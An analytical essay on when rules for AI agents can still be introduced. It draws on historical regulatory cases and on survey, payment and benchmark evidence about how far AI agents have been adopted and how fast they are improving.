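An identity system for agents has the same problem at the start. Nobody gains much from registering an agent until shops check the register, and shops have no reason to check an empty one. Benjamin Wiener, an executive at the technology services company Cognizant, proposed a voluntary register in The Hill (*A make-or-break moment for the AI economy*), partly so that small firms' agents would be as easy to find as those of large ones. GoDaddy, which joined the Agentic AI Foundation in 2026, wants every agent's identity to lead back to a real organisation. Internet domain names, which GoDaddy sells, are an obvious way to do this. A voluntary register needs a large company to go first, while the legal duty to register that Hadfield proposed would fill the register immediately. Governments can impose that duty late, but they would find it harder to replace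 several incompatible identity formats that businesses already use.

Wiener's larger worry is that network effects will leave a few companies in control of the market for agents. Governments are slow to undo that kind of control. Google has led internet search in the United States since the early 2000s. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 the judge banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine but refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. New technology may have done more than competition law to reopen that market.

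Permeability is harder still to limit, because nobody owns it. On this point Tomašev and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling's 1973 work on outcomes that no single person controls. His best-known example was the ice-hockey helmet. Players knew that helmets were safer, but no one wanted to give up a small advantage by being the only one to wear one, so many went without even though they would have voted for a rule that bound everybody. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for new players, and the last player without one retired in 1997.

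Online marketplaces are in a similar position. A marketplace that slowed agents' trades or capped their size would lose business to those that didn't, even if all of them would prefer a common limit. As agents bring in a larger share of sales, each marketplace has more to lose by moving first. A regulator could apply the limit only to new marketplaces or new kinds of agent, as the hockey league did with new players, but that would leave the largest existing channels unrestricted.

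### Three late attempts to make rules

The American stock market in 2010 suggests that entrenchment does not generally prevent new rules. High-frequency programs already did roughly half of the trading. The flash crash of 6 May began with a large automated sale of futures, and the Dow Jones index fell about 9% before recovering most of the loss within minutes. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

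Five weeks later, on 10 June, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved its first response, which required exchanges to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. In November the SEC required brokers to run automatic risk checks on orders before they reached an exchange. Finer price limits for individual shares followed in April 2013.

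Keeping proper records took much longer. The SEC proposed a single database of all orders in May 2010, adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. Brokers began sending data in June 2020, ten years after the crash. The SEC estimated that the system would cost the industry $2.4 billion to build and $1.7 billion a year to run. A pause needed only a new instruction at each exchange, but the database had to combine records that exchanges and brokers had kept in their own ways for decades. None of these rules removed high-frequency trading or the competition for speed behind it.

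Congress set liability rules for the internet early but never passed a general privacy law. In February 1996, when most Americans had never been online, it passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Social media companies later built their businesses on this protection, and Congress didn't make a significant exception until 2018, for sex trafficking. The early rule itself became entrenched, so acting early does not always keep options open.

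The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law in May 2000. Congress didn't pass one, advertising companies built an industry on tracking people, and general privacy bills stalled again in 2022 and 2024. Other governments were still able to pass privacy laws. The European Union's data protection regulation, which built on a weaker directive from 1995, took effect in 2018, and California's privacy law took effect in 2020. A study for the state estimated the law's initial cost to businesses at up to $55 billion. Narrower disclosure rules spread more easily. In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and by 2018 all 50 states had such a law.

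Car safety is the strongest evidence that a closed window can reopen. Americans already owned nearly 80 million cars when Congress passed the first national vehicle safety law in September 1966. New cars had to have seat belts from January 1968. The federal safety agency later estimated that its standards had added $839 to the price of an average 2001 car, and that the technologies they covered had saved about 600,000 lives by 2012. Deaths per mile driven in 2023 were less than a quarter of the 1966 level, although better roads, better medical care and drink-driving laws also contributed to the fall.

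The law could still work despite coming so late because it applied to new cars, which gradually replaced the old ones. Companies replace AI agents much faster than people replace cars, so a safety requirement for new agents could reach most of them within a year or two. But people kept dying during the delay, about 50,000 of them on American roads in 1966 alone. Even with the law in place, industry resistance could hold up individual rules. The government first proposed what became the airbag requirement in 1969, and the requirement didn't cover all new cars until the 1998 models.

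These cases probably make late rules look easier than they are, because they all involve technologies that some government did eventually regulate.

### How a crisis can reopen a window

The political scientist John Kingdon explained the timing of such laws in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Specialists work on proposals for years while politicians pay attention to other things. A "policy window" opens when a problem that people care about, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. Some windows are predictable, such as the one after an election or before a law expires, and others follow a crisis. Windows usually close quickly, because attention moves on or officials act and feel they have dealt with the problem.

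Kingdon's window depends on political attention, while the window for a guardrail depends on cost. A crisis can make people willing to spend more on replacing a protocol and can weaken opponents of the change, even though it doesn't make the replacement cheaper. In March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, the author of a bestselling book on dangerous cars. Congress passed the safety law six months later. By then it had become much harder for a senator to side with General Motors, although building a safe car was no easier than it had been in January.

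What comes out of a crisis depends largely on preparation. Stock exchanges had used market-wide trading halts since the 1980s, so after the 2010 crash they could adapt a tool they already knew. The SEC had proposed its risk checks for brokers that January, before the crash. Without a broadly acceptable proposal, a crisis may produce no new rules. In 2017 criminals stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, and Congress still passed no general privacy law. The AI incidents of 2026 may have opened a policy window for agents, but the result will also depend largely on whether a broadly acceptable proposal is ready.

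### Which windows close first

Each guardrail has its own window, and those for protocol design and market structure seem to close early. A protocol can gain a decisive lead while it carries little real business, and by the time harm appears, fixing it requires everybody to change together. The window for market structure closes more slowly, but a dominant company can use its profits to defend its position, and courts hesitate to break up something that millions of people use. The window for limits on permeability also seems to close early, since they get harder to agree on as more businesses earn money without them. Late 2026 still looks early enough for all three. MCP and A2A have both just made changes that broke existing software, and payment protocols are still competing.

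Liability and disclosure rules can be introduced late because they place duties on people and companies and don't require everyone to replace a shared technical system at once. Legislators can also apply them to new conduct or new products. Payment limits can be introduced late too, as long as most of the money agents spend passes through a few card networks. That would change if agents moved to digital currencies they can send to one another directly.

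Monitoring falls in between. The SEC introduced trading pauses within weeks, but a common database took ten years. The difference depended mostly on whether somebody had kept compatible records from the start. Liability depends on early records too. A legislature can pass a law in 2035 that makes owners pay for their agents' mistakes, but a victim can only use it if the protocols of 2026 made it possible to identify the agent's owner.

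## How far the adoption of AI and agents has gone

How long these windows stay open depends partly on how far agents have spread. Estimates of overall AI adoption range from about a quarter of businesses to nearly nine in ten, mostly because researchers measured different things. Figures on agents are scarcer and rougher. Many large companies now use agents for some real work, but employees still seem to start and supervise most of it, and the known purchases by agents are tiny.

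### The Census Bureau's survey

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks American employers in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The sample contains about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups that take turns, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks for a year. Only about 10% replied during the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). That produced about 117,000 replies, but even that many will give a biased estimate if the firms that answer use AI more, or less, than the firms that don't.

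The Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). On 17 November 2025 it began asking instead about AI in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to between 17% and 18%.

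The Census Bureau worded the old question to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Ramp, a corporate card company that publishes its own AI index, objected in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the question confused people and missed AI in finance, sales and customer service. The size of the jump in each industry supports this criticism. The measured rate rose by 159% in manufacturing, against 47% in professional services, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Many manufacturers were probably using AI in the office and not on the production line.

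Joining the two series into one line therefore shows a boom in November 2025 that didn't happen. Within the new series, growth has been steady. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks every release, puts AI use at 17.3% of firms for the two weeks to 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, a rise of about seven percentage points in 46 weeks. Single releases are noisy (the rate fell by 1.4 points in one fortnight early in 2026), so only the trend over several months is informative.

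The Bureau changed the wording a second time in October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. It now asks whether the business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", and adds that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two results under the new name were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the effect on the main figure looks small. But 13.9% of businesses now answer that they don't know whether they use it, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). That share was 10% or 11% at the end of 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. Leaving out the businesses that don't know would make the latest rate about 29%.

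Large firms use AI much more than small ones. By Willison's calculation, an average of 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI over the last six surveys before the renaming, up from around 30% in February. The figure was 21.1% for firms with five to nine staff and 23.3% for those with one to four. A year earlier, a chart from the investment company Apollo had seemed to show AI use among large firms falling from around 14% to 12% over a few weeks, under the old question. In hindsight, that apparent fall is very weak evidence about the trend.

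### What firms do with AI

The Census question can't distinguish a firm that used voice recognition once from a firm whose agents run its purchasing. The Bureau asked more detailed questions in its AI supplement between November 2025 and February 2026, and found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the supplement. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Bonney and colleagues found that distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common. Agents that deal with other companies' agents would be most likely to appear in sourcing, because that is where a firm decides what to buy and from whom.

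Workers sometimes use AI before their employers adopt it. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. The most common use of generative AI was writing or editing, in 85% of cases, followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Two-thirds of firms that used AI said it only helped people with existing tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

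All of this evidence bears on the use threshold, not on how much authority AI has been given. A manager who gets a sales strategy from a chatbot and one who lets an agent set prices could both tick "strategy and business development".

### Why other estimates are much higher

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI. Central banks ran the American, British and German surveys, and a university ran the Australian one. The American and British surveys don't pay respondents, and their staff check that respondents really are executives, because false claims to be one are a serious problem in paid online surveys.

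Part of the gap between 69% and the Census figure comes from what counted as using AI. The executives chose from a list that included text generation with large language models, data processing with machine learning, visual content, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and choosing any one item was enough. Text generation was the most popular item, chosen by 41%. A list also reminds people of uses they might forget if asked only whether they use AI.

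The other large difference is between counting firms and counting workers. A hypothetical town has nine shops that employ 5 people each and a factory that employs 455. Only the factory uses AI, and only 100 of its workers use it themselves. The town's adoption rate is then 10% if we count firms, 91% if we count workers whose employer uses AI, and 20% if we count workers who use AI themselves.

The real American figures for late 2025 follow the same pattern. Allen compares the Census estimate (18% of firms) with a household survey in which 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work, and with the American part of the executive survey, at 78%. *Firm Data on AI* describes the 78% as a share of firms, but Allen explains that it is weighted by employment, so it approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The weighting has a big effect because firms with at least 250 staff make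 up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers.

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the disagreement is differences in who was sampled and what was counted. These can't be the whole reason, because the Census supplement's own employment-weighted figure is 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from question wording and who answered. Allen suggests that people answering the Census survey may still have only substantial uses in mind, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI.

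The executives' answers suggest that use was shallow, whichever figure for the number of users is right. They used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than 90% reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. In the household survey, only 12% of the workforce used generative AI at work every day. These answers date from around the end of 2025, and use has grown since.

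Ramp's index relies on payments, so it doesn't depend on what respondents have in mind. A business counts as an adopter if it paid for an AI product or service through Ramp during the month. By that measure, 55.9% of Ramp's business customers were adopters in September 2026. The October figure was 56.8%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). But the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. It also counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

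The larger problem is that Ramp's customers are not typical. The St. Louis Fed says the index shows that more than half of all businesses paid for AI, but it only shows this for businesses that use Ramp. The index also doesn't support Ramp's own claim, in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, that the share of businesses using AI "is rapidly approaching 100%". TechInformed reported a reading of 56% for July, so the index has barely moved since the summer, although later revisions to Ramp's data may hide some growth.

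The highest estimate comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the firm's survey of May and June 2026, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. By this measure, a company with 80,000 employees would count as a user even if only its marketing team used AI regularly. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

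| Source | Who supplied the data | What counted as adoption | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, from Kent Applied | US employers, two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% of firms |
| Census supplement, from Bonney and colleagues | About 117,000 US employers, winter 2025–26 | Use in any business function | 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment |
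| Household survey, from Allen | US individuals, November 2025 | Use of generative AI at work | 41% of the workforce, 12% daily |
| Executive survey, from Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, winter 2025–26 | Current use of at least one AI technology | 69% of firms |
| Ramp index, from Kharazian | Ramp's US business customers, October 2026 | A payment for AI during the month | 56.8% of customers |
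| McKinsey survey, from Benaich | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly nine in ten |

The Census figure is the best estimate of how many American businesses use AI. It is probably too low for the argument about the window, because the scale premise concerns agents' share of economic activity, and a count of firms gives a three-person bakery the same weight as a national bank. A figure weighted by employment is closer to what the argument needs. But neither figure distinguishes agents from other AI, and the case for new guardrails depends mostly on agents.

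### Agents in pilots and in production

An agent is in production when it does ordinary work for real users and its mistakes have consequences. In a pilot, a company is trying the agent out and can end the trial quickly. An agent in production is more entrenched because other systems and people's jobs are built around it. Benaich suggests asking whether the work runs reliably with real users, at what scale, and with how much supervision, but few surveys cover all three.

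The research firm Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents. Only "a small minority" have them in meaningful production beyond chatbots with a few agent-like features, and large systems of several agents working together are rarer still. Forrester's public summary doesn't give the size of that minority, which is the figure needed to judge how far adoption has gone. Forrester also reports that more than half of enterprises have "agentic sprawl", meaning that agents multiply without central control, which can make survey counts of agents inaccurate.

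In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 23% of respondents said their organisations were "scaling" an agent system somewhere, and another 39% said theirs had begun to experiment, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. Most of those scaling agents were doing so in only one or two functions.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. The 2026 survey had roughly 600 such respondents, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 13-point rise. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. This is some of the best evidence that agents are spreading quickly but unevenly.

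The same survey looks less impressive when it goes function by function. Only 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Manufacturing came last at 3%. Chatbots are well ahead of agents. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, against about two in ten for agents. (That last figure probably reflects a stricter test than the 40% for large organisations, since scaling agents somewhere is easier than scaling them everywhere.)

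"Scaling" is also a respondent's description of their employer's progress, not a measure of how many agents the company runs, how much work they do or whether anyone checks it. McKinsey and Forrester both sell advice to companies that want to do more with AI, so they have an interest in reporting a large gap between ambition and results. But the gap is probably real, because the two firms found it with different surveys and the Census supplement also found that use was narrow.

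Spending is a rough guide to where AI use is heaviest. An agent calls a model many times to finish one task, so firms that run many agents should have large bills. In October 2026, the top 1% of Ramp's customers spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median customer spent $16.32, about as much as a single subscription. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. These businesses are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies.

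Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and Kharazian attributes their lead to coding agents. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks chatbots may explain the rise, so it might not involve agents. If agents did cause it, they have begun to spread beyond programming, though four months of data from one company are too little to be sure.

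Spending understates how fast use is growing, because prices are falling. Companies pay for AI models by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. The average price of a token on Ramp fell by 21% in a month, while businesses' spending on tokens from OpenAI and Anthropic rose by 2.1% and 0.5%. If the price of these two companies' tokens fell by about as much as the average, the number of tokens that businesses bought from them rose by more than a quarter. The actual figure could be quite different, since the average price also falls when businesses switch to cheaper models.

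### How much autonomy people give them

More tokens could mean more agents working alone or more employees working with AI. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tried to distinguish the two by comparing businesses' token use across the days of the week. If agents worked around the clock without direction, Sunday would account for close to one seventh of the week's tokens, or 14%. Its share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

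This is good evidence that much of American business does not yet run on agents that work without people, but weaker evidence about how closely people supervise the agents they use. An employee can give a coding agent a task at ten in the morning and check the result at five, and all the tokens will fall within the working day even though the agent worked alone for seven hours. An agent that answers customers will be active when customers contact it, whether or not a person reads its replies.

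Weekend work by agents may well have increased a lot despite the falling share, while daytime work by people using AI (and by agents that people had just started) increased even more. Sunday use will have grown if total use rose by more than about 56% over those three quarters. At anything like October's growth rate, total use would rise that much in two months.

The number of days on which firms use tokens and the share of companies scaling agents do not measure authority, because they do not show who approved each commitment. Counting the code changes that go live without review, or the orders placed in "Human Not Present" mode, would be much more useful for rule-making than another survey of whether firms use AI.

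### What agents buy

Purchases should be the easiest part of an agent economy to measure, because every payment is recorded. The best available figure is the roughly $20 million of orders that agents placed through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. At that daily rate, agents would spend about $1.8 billion a year, or around 0.15% of the more than $1.2 trillion that American shoppers spend online. The true annual figure for Stripe is probably lower, because those four days are among the busiest of the year.

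Stripe handles only some online payments, and no payment company can count every agent. An agent that clicks through a shop's website and types in its user's card number looks much like a person. When shops ban outside agents, the agents' makers have another reason not to disclose them. So the real total could be several times larger than Stripe's figure and still be a very small part of online shopping. Salesforce's forecast of "AI-driven sales" can't provide that total, because it must cover far more than purchases by agents.

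Judged by the use threshold, shopping agents are in use but remain marginal. The Stripe figure is almost no help in judging their authority, since it doesn't separate orders that users approved one by one, as Muse's users do, from orders that nobody saw. Payments between businesses are even harder to judge. The low use of AI in sourcing suggests that agents don't yet do much of companies' buying, but the supplement is almost a year old and had no separate question about agents.

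### Agents' counterparties and dependence on agents

None of these surveys and payment figures records whether the other side of a deal was also an agent. Apart from special cases such as stock markets, the evidence of deals between agents comes mostly from experiments like Anthropic's staff market, which traded about $4,000 of goods. The companies that run payment networks and agent directories are best placed to count such deals, since their systems can recognise registered agents on both sides, but their count would miss deals involving unregistered agents.

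There is no direct measure of dependence either, but employment gives some indication of it, since a firm that has kept its staff can more easily go back to working without agents. In the Census supplement, only 2.0% of firms reported that AI had reduced their total employment in the previous six months, and 2.3% reported an increase, according to Tabarrok. A study by Ramp found that businesses with high AI spending increased their headcount by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, but these businesses were already growing faster than others, according to TechInformed.

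Most firms could therefore probably still manage without AI, though they would be worse off. That may change as they use it for more of their work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions or invested more in changing their operations around it. Firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were no more likely to report job cuts, once the other two factors were taken into account. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that firms come to depend on AI much more when they reorganise around it than when their staff use a chatbot more often.

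The heaviest spenders on Ramp buy from several AI suppliers, so many of them could cope with losing one. They would have more trouble with a rule that applied to every supplier at once. An outage at one large provider would therefore be a poor test of how much firms depend on AI, unless researchers also recorded which firms switched to another provider and which went back to doing the work by hand.

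## The case for rapid adoption

People who expect agents to spread through the economy within a few years can accept that most firms still use AI lightly, because they think current use is a poor guide to future use. In their view, agents are improving quickly, and firms can install them without buying much else. A better agent reaches every customer on the day of its release, and a firm that waits may lose business to one that doesn't. AI also speeds up the research that improves AI. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

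### Capability and METR's time horizon

The best-known evidence that agents are improving is a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It shows each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the average (strictly, the geometric mean) of their successful times. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success *p* for a task of length *t*:

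*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of 30 minutes or less.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

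According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the leading model in January 2026 could do software tasks of about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the test had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do.

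METR published results from a harder set of tasks on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold each year, reaching about ten working weeks in late 2027 and two years of work in late 2028.

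The growth rate has held up better under checking than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Such an error is quite possible, since METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set. Modelling choices also affect the horizons. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

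The statistician William Fithian raised a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Small improvements in ability therefore produced large increases in models' measured time horizons within that range. This weakens comparisons with the early part of the chart, but it can't explain the rise from five hours to a working week.

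### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can usually score the result. Most jobs are messier, and METR warns that models do worse on messy tasks. It also warns that its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project well.

Its November update therefore included work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, against "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good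 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is enormous. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

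Critics replied that the benchmark index behind the extrapolation may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks employees ask for are impossible, no model will ever reach 80%.

The 50% figures support the rapid view much better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon on real work at OpenAI is therefore probably around two or three hours, even though agents already fail one time in five on tasks of about 12 minutes. An agent that succeeds half the time is good enough for a programmer who can easily test the result, but not for a finance department that wants it to pay suppliers without approval.

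Supporters of the rapid view can reasonably argue that gaps of this size will close soon if growth continues. At a doubling every 3.6 months, agents make up a hundredfold shortfall in about two years, whether it comes from a harder field or a need for higher reliability. METR has found similar exponential growth outside software, though from very different starting levels, and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

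The rapid view is compatible with poor performance on messy work today, but it requires that performance to improve about as fast as performance on software tests. Naam's most damaging claim is that it doesn't, based on OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations had implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, but another year of similarly slow growth would be strong evidence against the rapid view.

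### How much firms must change to use agents

Most new technologies need complementary investment in equipment, data, training and reorganisation before they produce benefits. Generative AI needed very little of this to reach its first users. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it in August 2025, not quite three years after the launch of ChatGPT. About 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM released its first in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic.

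*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) attributes this speed partly to the fact that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and that anyone who can type or speak can use it. But the comparison also favors AI, because the IBM computer cost at least $1,565, while people could try ChatGPT free on a machine they already owned. Trying a chatbot requires no commitment, so we can infer little from the comparison about how soon a firm will let an agent sign contracts.

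Some evidence suggests that people hand over more work once they have started using AI. Appel and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users gave Claude a complete task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77% of use was automation, compared with about half in the ordinary chat service. However, these categories describe how people divide up the work, so asking for a finished sales letter counts as handing over a complete task even if a manager reads the letter before it goes out.

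The stronger argument is that agents can do some of the installation themselves. When earlier technologies arrived, skilled workers had to find out how to use them. AI could now do this work and so speed up its own spread, an observation Appel and colleagues credit to the economist Anton Korinek. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a small example. Several of the company's teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Staff there say that coding agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

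OpenAI's experiments leave logs and code that an agent can read, but many firms keep their most important knowledge in old databases or in employees' memories. An agent might connect a wholesaler's invoices to its payment system in an afternoon and still have no record that the owner lets one longtime customer pay late. Appel and colleagues conclude that some firms may need to do costly work on their data before AI can handle complex tasks, and that this could hold back adoption.

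Better agents could reduce that cost by searching old emails and asking staff questions. But firms would first have to give them access to their emails, and many will hesitate over security or privacy. The premise is fairly convincing for businesses whose work is already in digital records, but much less so for others.

### Instant release and competition

AI agents avoid one source of delay that tractors faced, because manufacturers had to build and deliver every tractor. Once an AI company has trained a model, millions of customers can switch to it by changing a setting, and an agent that a firm has already installed can improve overnight. This advantage applies only to firms that have already connected an agent to their work.

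Anthropic's revenue shows how fast paid use can grow under these conditions. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its November securities filing. Quarterly growth slowed to about 47%, from 144% the quarter before, but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

Revenue is better evidence of adoption than survey answers, because customers have to pay. But a few heavy users account for most of that revenue, at least among Ramp's customers.

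Competition is supposed to push other firms to adopt agents too. In a made-up example, two freight brokers each make a 5% profit on sales and spend 30% of sales on staff. If agents cut one broker's staff costs by a third, it can lower its prices by up to 10% and earn as much as before. The other broker would lose money if it matched that price, so it has to adopt agents or lose customers. But if agents save only a tenth of staff costs, the first broker can lower its prices by only 3% without earning less, and the other can match that and stay profitable.

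Competition therefore forces firms to adopt only when the savings are large compared with their profit margins. Savings that large weren't yet usual last winter, when most executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on sales per employee. That could change quickly if agents improve. Appel and colleagues found that businesses cared more about what Claude could do than about what it cost, so a more capable model could attract customers who had ignored cheaper models.

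Competition can also slow the spread of agents. A company like Amazon, which blocks Meta's shopping agent, may want to use agents inside its own business while keeping everyone else's out. That would speed up adoption within firms but delay the point at which agents deal mostly with one another.

### AI research at AI companies

The companies that make AI agents seem to rely on them more heavily than anyone else. Anthropic reported in an October filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. By Anthropic's estimate, which uses ratings from its own models, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the total running time of research agents was below total human working time before June. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every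 one that a person worked.

OpenAI concludes that it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI does more of the research, capability could grow faster than the past trend, leaving less time to make rules.

Most of these figures measure activity rather than progress. METR tried to measure progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on one index of benchmark scores, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's broader estimate is also that progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it thinks AI probably caused most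 of the acceleration.

However, it found no decisive evidence of that cause. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the result as a serious warning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully carry out its own improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

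OpenAI's own data point to possible bottlenecks. Over the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents did very little high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in October they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). As agents take over the easy parts, the hard parts take up more of researchers' time and limit overall speed. Computing power may limit it too.

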